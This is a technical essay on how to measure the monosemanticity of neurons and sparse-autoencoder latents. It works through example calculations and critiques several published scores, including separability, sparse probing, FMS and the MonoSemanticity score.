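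$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |a_i - a_j|}{2 n^2 \bar a}$$

$$\text{lifetime sparseness} = \frac{1 - \bar a^2 \big/ \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i^2}{1 - 1/n}$$

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2\right)^2}$$

The first two measures suit activations that are never negative. Both are 0 for a unit that is equally active on every input and reach their maximum, which is 1 or just below, for a unit that is active on only one input. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and rises when most values are close together and a few are far away.

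Unit U has a mean activation of 0.26 and a mean squared activation of 0.74, so its lifetime sparseness is (1 − 0.0676/0.74)/0.999 = 0.91. Its Gini coefficient is also 0.91 and its kurtosis is 10. These values are high, but they would be the same if we reassigned U's 100 non-zero activations so that 25 fell on each topic, which would make the unit as polysemantic as four topics allow. The table compares both units with a perfect law detector, which fires at strength 1 on all 250 law passages and on nothing else.

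| Unit | Concept entropy (bits) | Gini | Lifetime sparseness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| U's activations, spread evenly over four topics | 2.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| Perfect law detector | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.3 |

The perfect detector comes last on all three label-free measures because a quarter of the passages are about law, so it has to fire often. These measures depend mainly on how common a unit's triggers are, so a unit with five rare, unrelated meanings scores better than a unit with one common meaning.

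"Sparsity" has another sense for SAEs, where researchers usually report $L_0$, the number of latents active on one input. $L_0$ describes how the whole dictionary responds to one input, not how one latent responds to many. Dividing it by the number of latents gives the average firing rate. If an SAE has about 16,000 latents and 116 are active on each token, the average latent fires on about 0.7% of tokens. This rate doesn't show whether each latent fires on related inputs.

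In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to the usual way of judging SAEs. They tested SAEs on words with several senses and found that designs with a better trade-off between reconstruction error and $L_0$ did not necessarily extract more monosemantic features.

### Distance between the distributions

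The third approach uses concept labels again and compares a unit's activations on one concept with its activations on the others. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) first tried a simpler method. They listed the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each concept in a data set, then measured how much the lists overlapped. With four parts of speech as the concepts, all four lists shared about 38% of their units in the language model Gemma-2-2B, and about 18% in an SAE trained on it.

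Fereidouni and colleagues considered this too coarse because it treats every shared unit as equally mixed. A unit might respond to nouns and verbs at the same strength, or weakly to nouns and strongly to verbs. In the second case, one can tell from its activation which is present, and an intervention can target the range of values that belongs to one concept. They argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, even though it fires for more than one concept, because its activation distributions for the two concepts are separable.

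The idea builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations for a given concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that most polysemantic neurons have distinct means for different concepts, with limited overlap. The broader analysis behind the second claim covers only seven neurons, across 14 classes. One neuron in the study has distributions that overlap completely, so separation needs to be measured for each unit.

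To measure it, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the distribution $f_i$ of a unit's activation on each of $k$ concepts and average them into a mixture $M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its parts:

$$\text{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)$$

If all the distributions are identical, mixing them changes nothing and the divergence is 0. If no two of them overlap, an activation value identifies its concept exactly, and the divergence is $\log_2 k$, the number of bits needed to pick one concept out of $k$. The separability score takes the square root, which turns the divergence into a distance, and scales it to run from 0 to 1:

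$$D = \frac{\sqrt{\text{JSD}}}{\sqrt{\log_2 k}}$$

Unit U takes only three values, so we can calculate its score by hand. The columns give the share of passages on each topic at each activation. Passages that don't activate U count as zeros.

| Activation | Law | Sport | Music | Medicine | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
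| Entropy (bits) | 0.904 | 0.402 | 0 | 0 | 0.541 |

The average entropy of the four topics is (0.904 + 0.402)/4 = 0.327 bits, so

$$\text{JSD} = 0.541 - 0.327 = 0.215 \text{ (before rounding the terms)}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{0.215}{2}} = 0.33$$

When the concepts are equally common, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information that Morcos and colleagues used alongside their selectivity index. U's activation therefore provides 0.215 of the 2 bits needed to identify a passage's topic, or 11%. $D$ is the square root of this share, which makes the share look larger than it is. Squaring any value of $D$ converts it back to a share of the information.

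### A unit with four levels and a unit with one

The score is high when a unit's activation distributions for different topics are well separated, even if the unit fires for every topic. For example, a hypothetical unit fires on every passage, at strength 1 for law, 2 for sport, 3 for music and 4 for medicine. The four distributions never overlap, so the divergence is 2 bits and the score is 1, the maximum. But the unit's purity is 0.25 and its concept entropy is 2 bits, the worst possible values for four topics.

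The second is the perfect law detector. Its activation is 1 on law and 0 on everything else, so the mixture has a 1 in four chance of being 1. The parts have no entropy, and the divergence is simply the entropy of the mixture:

$$\text{JSD} = -(0.25 \log_2 0.25 + 0.75 \log_2 0.75) = 0.811, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{0.811}{2}} = 0.64$$

The perfect law detector loses points because its activation can't distinguish sport from music or medicine, a distinction that a detector for a single concept doesn't need to make. A unit that fires equally on law and sport and on nothing else scores 0.71, more than the detector's 0.64, because an even split of the topics carries more information than a split of one against three. A unit that fires on everything *except* law also scores 0.64.

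Fereidouni and colleagues avoid the worst of this by setting $D$ to 1, without using the formula, when all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. This rule gives the law detector the correct score. But if the detector also fires at its usual strength on one sport passage out of 250, the rule no longer applies and the score falls from 1 to 0.63. One mislabelled passage would be enough to cause this drop.

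The four-level unit is hard to call monosemantic in the ordinary sense. Seeing that it is active tells us nothing about the topic unless we also know its exact value and which topic each value represents. A similar problem arises in later layers. A ReLU neuron that reads only this unit is active either above some cut-off or below it, so it can't respond to music alone, because music, at 3, lies between sport and medicine. The label would fit only if the four concepts were stages of a single quantity, such as mild, moderate, strong and extreme praise, since we'd expect a unit that tracks that quantity to have four levels. The score can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on the concepts' meaning or order.

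The score measures how easily someone could read the concept off the unit's activation, which is different from whether the unit fires for only one concept. It is still useful to know, and Fereidouni and colleagues found that layers with higher average scores also allowed more selective removal of a concept.

### Scores for Gemma and DeepSeek

Fereidouni and colleagues averaged $D$ over all the units in a layer, both for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B and for GemmaScope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The published version covers five data sets: encyclopedia entries (DBpedia), named entities, emotions, news articles (AG News) and parts of speech. The first version (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, instead of named entities and parts of speech. The table includes the SST-2 result from that version because it changes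 the overall pattern of results.

| Data set (number of concepts) | Base model | 16k latents, 116 active | 16k latents, 285 active | 65k latents, 93 active | 65k latents, 197 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.543 | 0.680 | 0.644 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.511 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.389 | 0.446 | 0.407 |
| AG News (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.567 | 0.709 | 0.626 |
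| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.425 | 0.600 | 0.549 |
| SST-2 (2), first version only | 0.183 | 0.386 | – | 0.219 | – |

Every SAE scores higher than the base model on every data set. The same is true of the second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Its units average between 0.291 and 0.436, and the latents of its SAE average between 0.597 and 0.718.

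The published version also concludes that larger SAEs consistently separate concepts better. This holds on all five of its data sets for the two SAEs with similar numbers of active latents (116 in the smaller, 93 in the larger). It does not hold on SST-2, where the larger SAE scores 0.219, barely above the base model, and the smaller one scores 0.386. Size also matters less than the main comparison suggests, since the larger SAE with 197 active latents does worse than the smaller one with 116 on news, emotions and named entities.

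Whenever the published version compares two SAEs of the same size, the sparser one scores higher. The first version also contains exceptions to this pattern. On SST-2, reducing the number of active latents from 116 to 55 lowered the score by 18%, and Fereidouni and colleagues concluded that more sparsity does not always make an SAE more interpretable. The published conclusion omits that remark, but I would keep it because the later results don't contradict it.

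### Whether silence counts

The averages for SAEs are surprisingly high. With 14 concepts, a perfect detector of one concept would score only 0.31 by the bare formula, but the latents average up to 0.680 on DBpedia. These scores are even more surprising because the latents fire so rarely. In the larger SAE with 93 active latents, the average latent fires on about 0.14% of tokens. If the calculation included its zero activations, its activation could provide at most about 0.02 bits of information about a text's class, and its score could not exceed about 0.07. Even if it fired ten times as often on this data set, the limit would be only 0.20.

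So the reported averages can't come from applying the bare formula to all latents with the zeros included. Fereidouni and colleagues must have left out the zeros, applied the special rule to a great many latents, or averaged only over latents that fire often. They don't state how they treat zeros, but their plots of individual latents show only positive activations, which suggests they left the zeros out. The special rule also makes more sense without zeros, because a perfect detector then has activations on only one concept and there is no second distribution to compare.

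Without its zeros, unit U's activation is always 3 on law and always 1 on sport, and it has no activations on music or medicine. The two remaining distributions don't overlap, so scaling for two concepts gives U a score of 1, compared with 0.33 when zeros are included. The higher score ignores the 170 law passages on which U doesn't activate.

Stray activations are an even bigger problem here. If the perfect law detector also fires on one sport passage, its score depends on how strongly it fires there. The score drops from 1 to 0 if it fires at its usual strength, because the law and sport distributions are then identical, but stays at 1 if the strength is clearly different, because the distributions are then completely separate. A sensible implementation would ignore concepts on which a unit fires only a handful of times. Fereidouni and colleagues describe such a limit only for their concept-removal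 experiments, where they exclude a latent that fires on less than 10% of a concept's examples.

Rare latents can also get high scores by chance. A latent that fires only once automatically satisfies the special rule. With four equally common concepts, a latent that fires twice at random satisfies it a quarter of the time. A latent that fires five times on each of four concepts will probably produce 20 slightly different values. If the histogram bins are narrow enough, these values look like four separate distributions, although smoothing the estimates reduces the effect. Larger SAEs have more rare latents, so this could explain part of their advantage. It doesn't raise the base model's scores, because all the base model's units are active on every input and the special rule never applies to them.

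The base model is also easy to beat because of how Fereidouni and colleagues define its neurons. They use the coordinates of a layer's hidden state and intervene on them after the layer has added its output to the residual stream. The individual axes have no special role there, so we'd expect coordinates to mix concepts. A comparison with the neurons inside a feed-forward block would be a harder test.

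The latents may still be better separated than the base model's units. The plots show some latents whose activations on news about sport, business and science fall in clearly different ranges, and others whose activations overlap completely. But we can't tell from an average of 0.680 how many latents respond to one concept, how many respond to several at different strengths, and how many fired too rarely to judge. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* identifies the need for concept labels as the main limitation of this score. I think the treatment of zeros is a more serious problem for anyone who has the labels, and that reporting each latent's firing rate on every concept next to its separability score would largely fix it.

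## Predicting a concept from a single unit

The separability score measures how well a given unit's activation distinguishes concepts. Researchers can also start from a concept and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the concept is present in the input. If the probe does well using only one unit, that unit carries most of the information needed to predict the concept. The unit is not necessarily monosemantic, because a unit can predict one concept almost perfectly and still fire for others.

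### Sparse probing

The standard method comes from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons. Trying every possible set of $k$ neurons takes too long in a large layer, so researchers usually rank the neurons first. Herbst and colleagues rank them by how much their mean activation differs between positive examples ($y = 1$) and negative ones ($y = 0$):

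$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

They keep the $k$ neurons with the largest $a_j$, call this set $S_k$, and train a logistic regression on those neurons alone:

$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - \sum_{j \in S_k} w_j h_j\big)}$$

With $k = 1$, the probe has only one weight, so it is a cut-off on one neuron's activation. The researchers repeat the procedure with larger $k$ and compare F1 on held-out examples. If F1 rises only from 0.95 with one neuron to 0.96 with 64, one neuron is enough, but if it rises from 0.60 to 0.95, the probe needs several.

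Unit U's $a_j$ for law is 0.93, the same as the numerator of its selectivity index. On a test set that is half law and half other topics, a probe that predicts law whenever U fires has a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.48. A classifier that ignores U and always answers "law" does better, with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 scores from probes therefore need to be compared with this baseline, which rises with the share of positive examples.

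The ranking can also miss the best neuron, because $a_j$ depends on a neuron's scale. A neuron that fires at 0.1 on every law passage and at 0 on everything else is a perfect detector, but it would rank below U because its $a_j$ is only 0.1. Gurnee and colleagues compare several alternatives, including an exact search that is feasible only for small $k$.

### One unit per concept, or one concept per unit

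Gurnee and colleagues probed language models for 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors" and "social security", using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. For each phrase, they found many single neurons that separated the phrase from the negative examples almost perfectly. When they tested some of these neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The probing data had contained too few of those phrases to reveal that the neurons were highly polysemantic.

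Even a test with random negative examples can miss a second trigger if it is rare. One neuron predicted whether a token was in the title of a scientific paper with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. A hypothetical neuron that fired on every title token and on 5% of all other tokens would have an F1 of 0.98 on a balanced test set. In ordinary text, where perhaps 1 token in 100 is in a title, its purity would be only 0.17. The real neuron's other activations were on section titles, so it may well have one meaning, "title of any kind", which is broader than the label.

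Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out the general problem. Write $C$ for the set of inputs that carry a concept and $N_i$ for the firing set of unit $i$. One can start from the concept and list the units that fire on all of its examples,

$$f(C) = \{\, i : C \subseteq N_i \,\}$$

or start from unit $i$ and look for the concepts that make up $N_i$. In their illustration, units 1, 2 and 4 all fire on tigers, but unit 4 also fires on cars. Unit 4 is a correct answer to "which units detect tigers?", but "tiger" is only half an answer to "what does unit 4 detect?"

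Having one unit per concept does not imply having one concept per unit, or the reverse. If unit 4 were the only unit for tigers and also the only unit for cars, each concept would have one unit, but unit 4 would have two meanings. If units 1 and 2 both fired only on tigers, each would have one meaning, but tigers would have two units. Single-unit prediction bears on whether a concept has one unit, and purity bears on whether a unit has one concept.

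A low F1 at $k = 1$ is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model might have no single neuron for athletes because it has separate neurons for footballers, tennis players and so on. It might also represent "living female footballer" with three neurons, one for each word. In both cases a probe needs several neurons, although none of them is polysemantic. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) proves that a linear combination of latents can predict a concept perfectly even when every individual latent matches it arbitrarily badly.

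### Neurons inside experts

Chaudhari and colleagues found less superposition in toy mixture-of-experts models than in toy dense models, which have a single feed-forward block in each layer. Herbst and colleagues used sparse probing to test whether this holds in real language models, comparing six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. They probed for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language), 20 elements of program code and 10 surface properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive, and trained the probes on three quarters of the data.

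Neurons inside experts had higher F1 scores than neurons in dense layers in nearly every comparison. The gap was largest at $k = 1$, where the expert neurons' scores were often close to perfect. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, so total size doesn't explain the difference. Models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts in a layer, beat Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

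Two design choices make these results hard to interpret. The first is that Herbst and colleagues test an expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it. They do this to measure the representation within the expert, and it reflects how the model runs, since an expert computes nothing for the other tokens. But it also excludes the concept's examples that went elsewhere, whereas a dense neuron is tested on all of them. Suppose that an expert receives 300 of 2,500 verbs and one of its neurons fires on 290 of those 300. The neuron's recall is 0.97 on the filtered data but 0.12 on all the verbs.

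The filter also upsets the balance between positive and negative examples. If 90 of the 100 tokens that reach an expert are numerals, a classifier that always predicts "numeral" has an F1 of 0.95. Logistic regression on a neuron that carries no information will tend towards this prediction, and adding neurons can then improve F1 very little. The resulting curve would be high and flat, as we would expect from a monosemantic neuron, but the high F1 would come from the router's selection of tokens.

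The second choice is to report only the best layer for each concept and each $k$, and the best expert within that layer. Herbst and colleagues want to compare each architecture at its best, which is reasonable because a concept may be clear in one layer and absent from another. But the best result is chosen from 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and only 36 layers in the dense Qwen3-4B. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, with 78 of them used for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

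Choosing the best of many probes inflates the reported score, especially when each probe is tested on few tokens. Suppose every probe in both models has a true accuracy of 0.80 and their errors are independent. The best of 6,144 probes tested on 78 tokens would score about 0.95 by luck, while the best of 36 tested on 1,250 tokens would score about 0.82. Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they seem to have chosen the best expert using the same tokens on which they report its score. The inflation would also be smaller for Mixtral, which has 256 experts and about 312 test tokens for each, so inflation could explain part of the trend with routing sparsity.

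Real experts differ in quality and their errors are correlated, so the actual inflation is probably smaller than in this illustration. The finding may well be right, but two more checks would strengthen the evidence. One is to score each neuron on all 5,000 tokens, counting its activation as zero wherever the router does not select its expert. The other is to repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the filter and the choice of the best expert.

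Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. They treat a high F1 at $k = 1$ as a sign that the expert contains a monosemantic neuron for the concept, but the neurons for two-word phrases show that a high F1 doesn't imply this. They also label whole experts automatically, which is separate evidence about experts rather than single neurons.

### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

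Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, combine three measurements of this kind into one score for SAE latents, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). Their classifier is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, each of whether one latent's activation exceeds some value. They calculate the score for each concept in four steps.

1. Train a tree to separate examples with the concept from examples without it. The first question uses the most informative latent, and the accuracy of that question alone is $\text{acc}_0$. On balanced data, 0.5 is chance.
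2. Remove that latent, train a new tree, and record the accuracy of its first question, $\text{acc}_1$. The local score is the loss of accuracy, doubled so that it can reach 1:

$$\text{local} = 2\,(\text{acc}_0 - \text{acc}_1)$$

3. Return to the first tree and let it use more latents, recording its accuracy $\text{cum}_i$ after each of $n$ additions, until it is almost perfect. The global score is 1 minus the average gain over the best single latent:

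$$\text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{cum}_i - \text{acc}_0)$$

4. Multiply the accuracy of the best latent by the mean of the two scores:

$$\text{FMS} = \text{acc}_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

For several concepts, they average the finished scores. A variant, FMS@5, removes the five best latents in step 2 instead of one.

Härle and colleagues illustrate the formula with a publicly available SAE for Llama-3-8B. Its best latent has an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it lowers the accuracy by only 0.05, so the local score is 0.10. The global score is 0.79. The result is

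$$0.75 \times \frac{0.10 + 0.79}{2} = 0.33$$

The paper reports 0.34. The three inputs match the averages over the three data sets used to test this SAE, and the SAE's final scores on those data sets (0.37, 0.42 and 0.24) average 0.34. The difference therefore probably arises because the paper calculates the product for each data set and then averages the products, rather than multiplying the averages.

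### Ordinary and guided autoencoders

Härle and colleagues also propose a guided SAE, which reserves one latent for each concept. An extra term in the training objective pushes that latent towards 1 on tokens labelled with the concept and towards 0 on all other tokens. The other latents train as usual. They compare the guided SAE with an ordinary SAE of the same size trained on the same texts, and they also fine-tune the public SAE with labels. The concepts are toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as telephone numbers.

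| FMS, removing one latent | Ordinary SAE | Guided SAE | Public SAE | Public SAE after guided fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Private information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

On average, guidance raises the accuracy of the best latent from 0.70 to 0.86 and the local score from 0.02 to 0.29. The ordinary SAE needs 41 latents to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's best one. But the ordinary SAE is a weak baseline, at least for toxicity, where the public SAE, also trained without labels, scored higher than the guided one.

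The larger problem is that the guided SAE's training objective and the score use the same kind of labels. The guided SAE contains a supervised classifier for each concept, and the score measures how accurate that classifier is and how much worse the other latents are. In all 26 cases, the most informative latent was the one reserved for the concept. This shows that the training worked, which is useful for anyone who needs to know which latent detects a concept, but it is not independent evidence that the reserved latent has only one meaning. For example, a latent that learned to respond to "shall" would predict Shakespearean style well on new passages from the same collection, but it would also fire on contracts.

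If guidance made latents more monosemantic in general, single latents should also become better at predicting concepts not used in training. Härle and colleagues ran both SAEs on SAE-Bench, a standard set of tests that includes single-latent probes. The probes' accuracy changed from 0.766 to 0.754 for the SAEs trained on toxicity data, from 0.738 to 0.745 for Shakespeare and from 0.740 to 0.747 for private information. The improvement seems confined to the reserved latents.

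*AlignSAE* (2025) reports a similar contrast between an ordinary SAE and one trained with concept labels. For each concept, it computes every latent's share of the average activation and, from these shares, an effective number of latents. In the ordinary SAE this number was in the hundreds or thousands. The measure exaggerates the spread, though, because a latent that is active on every text counts towards every concept.

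### What the formula rewards

We can test FMS on simple cases with balanced data in which the right verdict is clear. If one latent fires on exactly the concept's examples and no other latent helps, $\text{acc}_0$ is 1, accuracy falls to 0.5 when we remove the latent, and the score is 1. Now add an exact copy of the latent. Removing one of the two costs nothing, so the local score drops to 0. There is nothing to gain from adding latents, so the global score stays at 1, and the result is

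$$1 \times \frac{0 + 1}{2} = 0.5$$

Both latents are perfectly pure, but the score has halved. FMS@5 would remove both copies and restore the score to 1, but it would do the same for any concept with up to five copies.

At the other extreme, suppose that no latent predicts the concept better than chance, alone or in combination. Step 3 would never end, because accuracy never becomes almost perfect, so any working version has to cap the number of added latents. With a cap, the average gain is 0 and the global score is 1. The result is $0.5 \times (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25$, only slightly below the ordinary SAE's average of 0.27. The global score is high whenever extra latents don't help, whether the first latent was already perfect or all of them are useless.

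| Case | Purity of the best latent | F1 at $k = 1$ | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent fires on exactly the concept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical latents do so | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two latents each fire on a different half of the concept | 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| One latent fires on the concept and on another that the test data lack | 1 in the test data, lower elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| No latent predicts the concept | 0.5 (chance) | 0.67 at most | 0.25 |

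The third case matters because it resembles what real SAEs do. Either latent alone has an accuracy of 0.75, removing it doesn't lower accuracy, and adding the other raises accuracy to 1, so the score is $0.75 \times (0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.28$. The ordinary SAE also scores 0.28 for Shakespearean style and for private information. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0.28 whether a concept is spread over mixed latents or divided neatly between pure ones.

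The local score also drops when another latent detects something narrower. In the guided SAE, the second-best latent for toxicity responds to particular swear words. Its meaning is clear, but it predicts toxicity fairly well, so it lowers the toxicity latent's score. The fourth case is the most serious failure for anyone who uses FMS to measure monosemanticity in the usual sense, because a latent with two meanings gets the maximum score.

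### Splitting and absorption

Concepts spread over several latents in at least two ways. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied both in *A is for Absorption*, using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known.

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE divides a concept into narrower ones. In one GemmaScope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens that begin with a capital "L" and another for those that begin with a lower-case "l". They detect splits with sparse probes, and count a latent as part of a split if adding it to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after looking at examples in which F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold, and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. Splitting does little harm to interpretation, because both of the narrower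 concepts are easy to recognize.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another GemmaScope SAE has a latent that seems to detect words beginning with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", which activates a separate latent for that word. The "short" latent's direction includes a component of the "begins with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction, which still contains the information about the first letter.

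Sparsity explains why this happens. The word "short" always begins with "S", so separate latents for the word and its first letter would both have to fire, whereas one latent that points in the combined direction can represent both features. If the two feature directions are at right angles and every direction has length 1, the separate latents have a total activation of 2 and the combined latent has $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good, so an objective that penalizes total activation favours the combined latent.

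Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 combined the directions of both features.

Absorption lowers a latent's coverage but not its purity. Suppose that 1,000 tokens begin with "S", that the main latent fires on 900 of them and on nothing else, and that 20 word-specific latents each fire on a different 5 of the remaining 100. The main latent has a purity of 1, a coverage of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.947. Adding a second latent raises F1 only to 0.950, and this increase is far below the threshold for a split. A flat curve of F1 against $k$ therefore does not rule out absorption.

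Chanin and colleagues therefore measure absorption separately. They take words that the main latents miss but a probe on the full activations classifies correctly, and check whether one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several latents or the main latent still fires weakly.

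Researchers can allow for splitting by matching a concept to a group of latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* picks the latent that best fits the labels, then repeats this on the examples not yet covered until F1 stops improving. The group counts as active if any of its latents fires. This rule works for the two "L" latents, but not for a concept such as "striped belly", for which a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies would both have to fire. Zhang and colleagues instead require every latent in the group to fire. The first study also found that larger dictionaries get better matches simply because they offer more candidates, so it subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. A similar correction would help wherever researchers report the best of many units.

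Absorption can also be partial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a "soft" form in which the general and the specific latent both fire, but the general one fires more weakly when the specific one is strong. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduce complete absorption but remain prone to the soft form. Soft absorption has no effect on a latent's coverage when the activation threshold is zero, because a weak activation still counts as firing, but at a higher threshold the latent would appear to miss those examples.

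## Similarity of the inputs that activate a unit

Purity, separability and probing all need labelled examples, so they cannot show that a unit responds to a concept nobody has labelled. Coherence scores avoid labels by measuring how similar the inputs in a unit's firing set are. A unit that fires on pictures of parrots can score high without labels because the pictures resemble one another. But researchers still have to decide what counts as similar, and two inputs can share a concept while having little else in common.

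### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score for image models. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Pass $N$ images through an image encoder, a separate network that turns each image into a vector, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between the vectors of every two images.
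2. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the results $\tilde a_n$.
3. Give each pair of images the weight $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$.
4. Average the similarities with these weights, leaving out pairs of an image with itself:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

A pair counts fully only if both images activate the unit strongly, so the measure doesn't require choosing a threshold or a number of top images. Pach and colleagues leave text to future work, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose two passages have a similarity of 0.6 if they share a topic and 0.1 if they don't. Unit U's activations of 3 on law and 1 on sport scale to 1 and 1/3.

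| Pair | Number of pairs | Weight of each | Total weight | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and law | 3,160 | 1 | 3,160 | 0.6 |
| Law and sport | 1,600 | 1/3 | 533 | 0.1 |
| Sport and sport | 190 | 1/9 | 21 | 0.6 |

$$\text{MS} = \frac{3160 \times 0.6 + 533 \times 0.1 + 21 \times 0.6}{3714} = 0.53$$

A unit that fired only on law would score 0.60, and one that gave all 1,000 passages the same weight would score 0.22.

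The paper's preprint gives a different formula, which divides by the number of pairs in the whole collection instead of by the pairs' total weight. With this formula, U would score 0.004. A latent that fired at full strength on only 50 of 50,000 images could not score above one millionth, however similar the 50 images were. Both versions of the paper report scores of up to 1.00, so the reported scores must come from the published formula.

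That formula has a shortcut. If $u_n$ is the vector of image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n u_n \big\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\big(\sum_n \tilde a_n\big)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}$$

This needs one pass through the images instead of a comparison of every pair. It also sets a lower limit on the score, because a squared length can't be negative. For a unit that fires equally on $n$ images, the limit is $-1/(n-1)$.

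Pach and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and used DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, as the encoder. In their widest SAE for CLIP's last layer, with 64 latents for every coordinate, the lowest score is −0.12. Given the limit, a score that low is possible only if the latent's weight is concentrated on about nine images or fewer. The highest score in the same SAE, 1.00, may well also come from a latent that fires on very few images. If a latent fires on just two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, so two near-identical photographs of anything would score 1. The average score in this SAE is 0.13, lower than the 0.23 of an SAE a sixteenth of its size. The best score in an SAE is therefore a poor guide to its other latents, and even a single latent's score needs to be reported with the number of images it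 is based on.

### Neurons that fire on everything

Pach and colleagues found that the best ordinary neuron in each CLIP layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best latent in an SAE with no more latents than the layer has coordinates scored between 0.57 and 0.86. The figure for neurons looks odd because, in the preprint, the neurons in every layer average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less. It would be surprising if thousands of neurons were all mixed to almost exactly the same degree.

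Dense activations are a more likely explanation. A latent is zero on most images, but an ordinary neuron has some activation on all of them, and most of its values are well above 0 after rescaling. Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 on 500 photographs of ice hockey and 0.4 on the other 49,500 images. If every pair of hockey photographs has a similarity of 0.6 and every other pair of images has a similarity of 0.0135, the hockey pairs make up only 0.06% of the total weight, and the neuron scores 0.014. A latent that was active on the same 500 photographs and zero on the rest would score 0.60.

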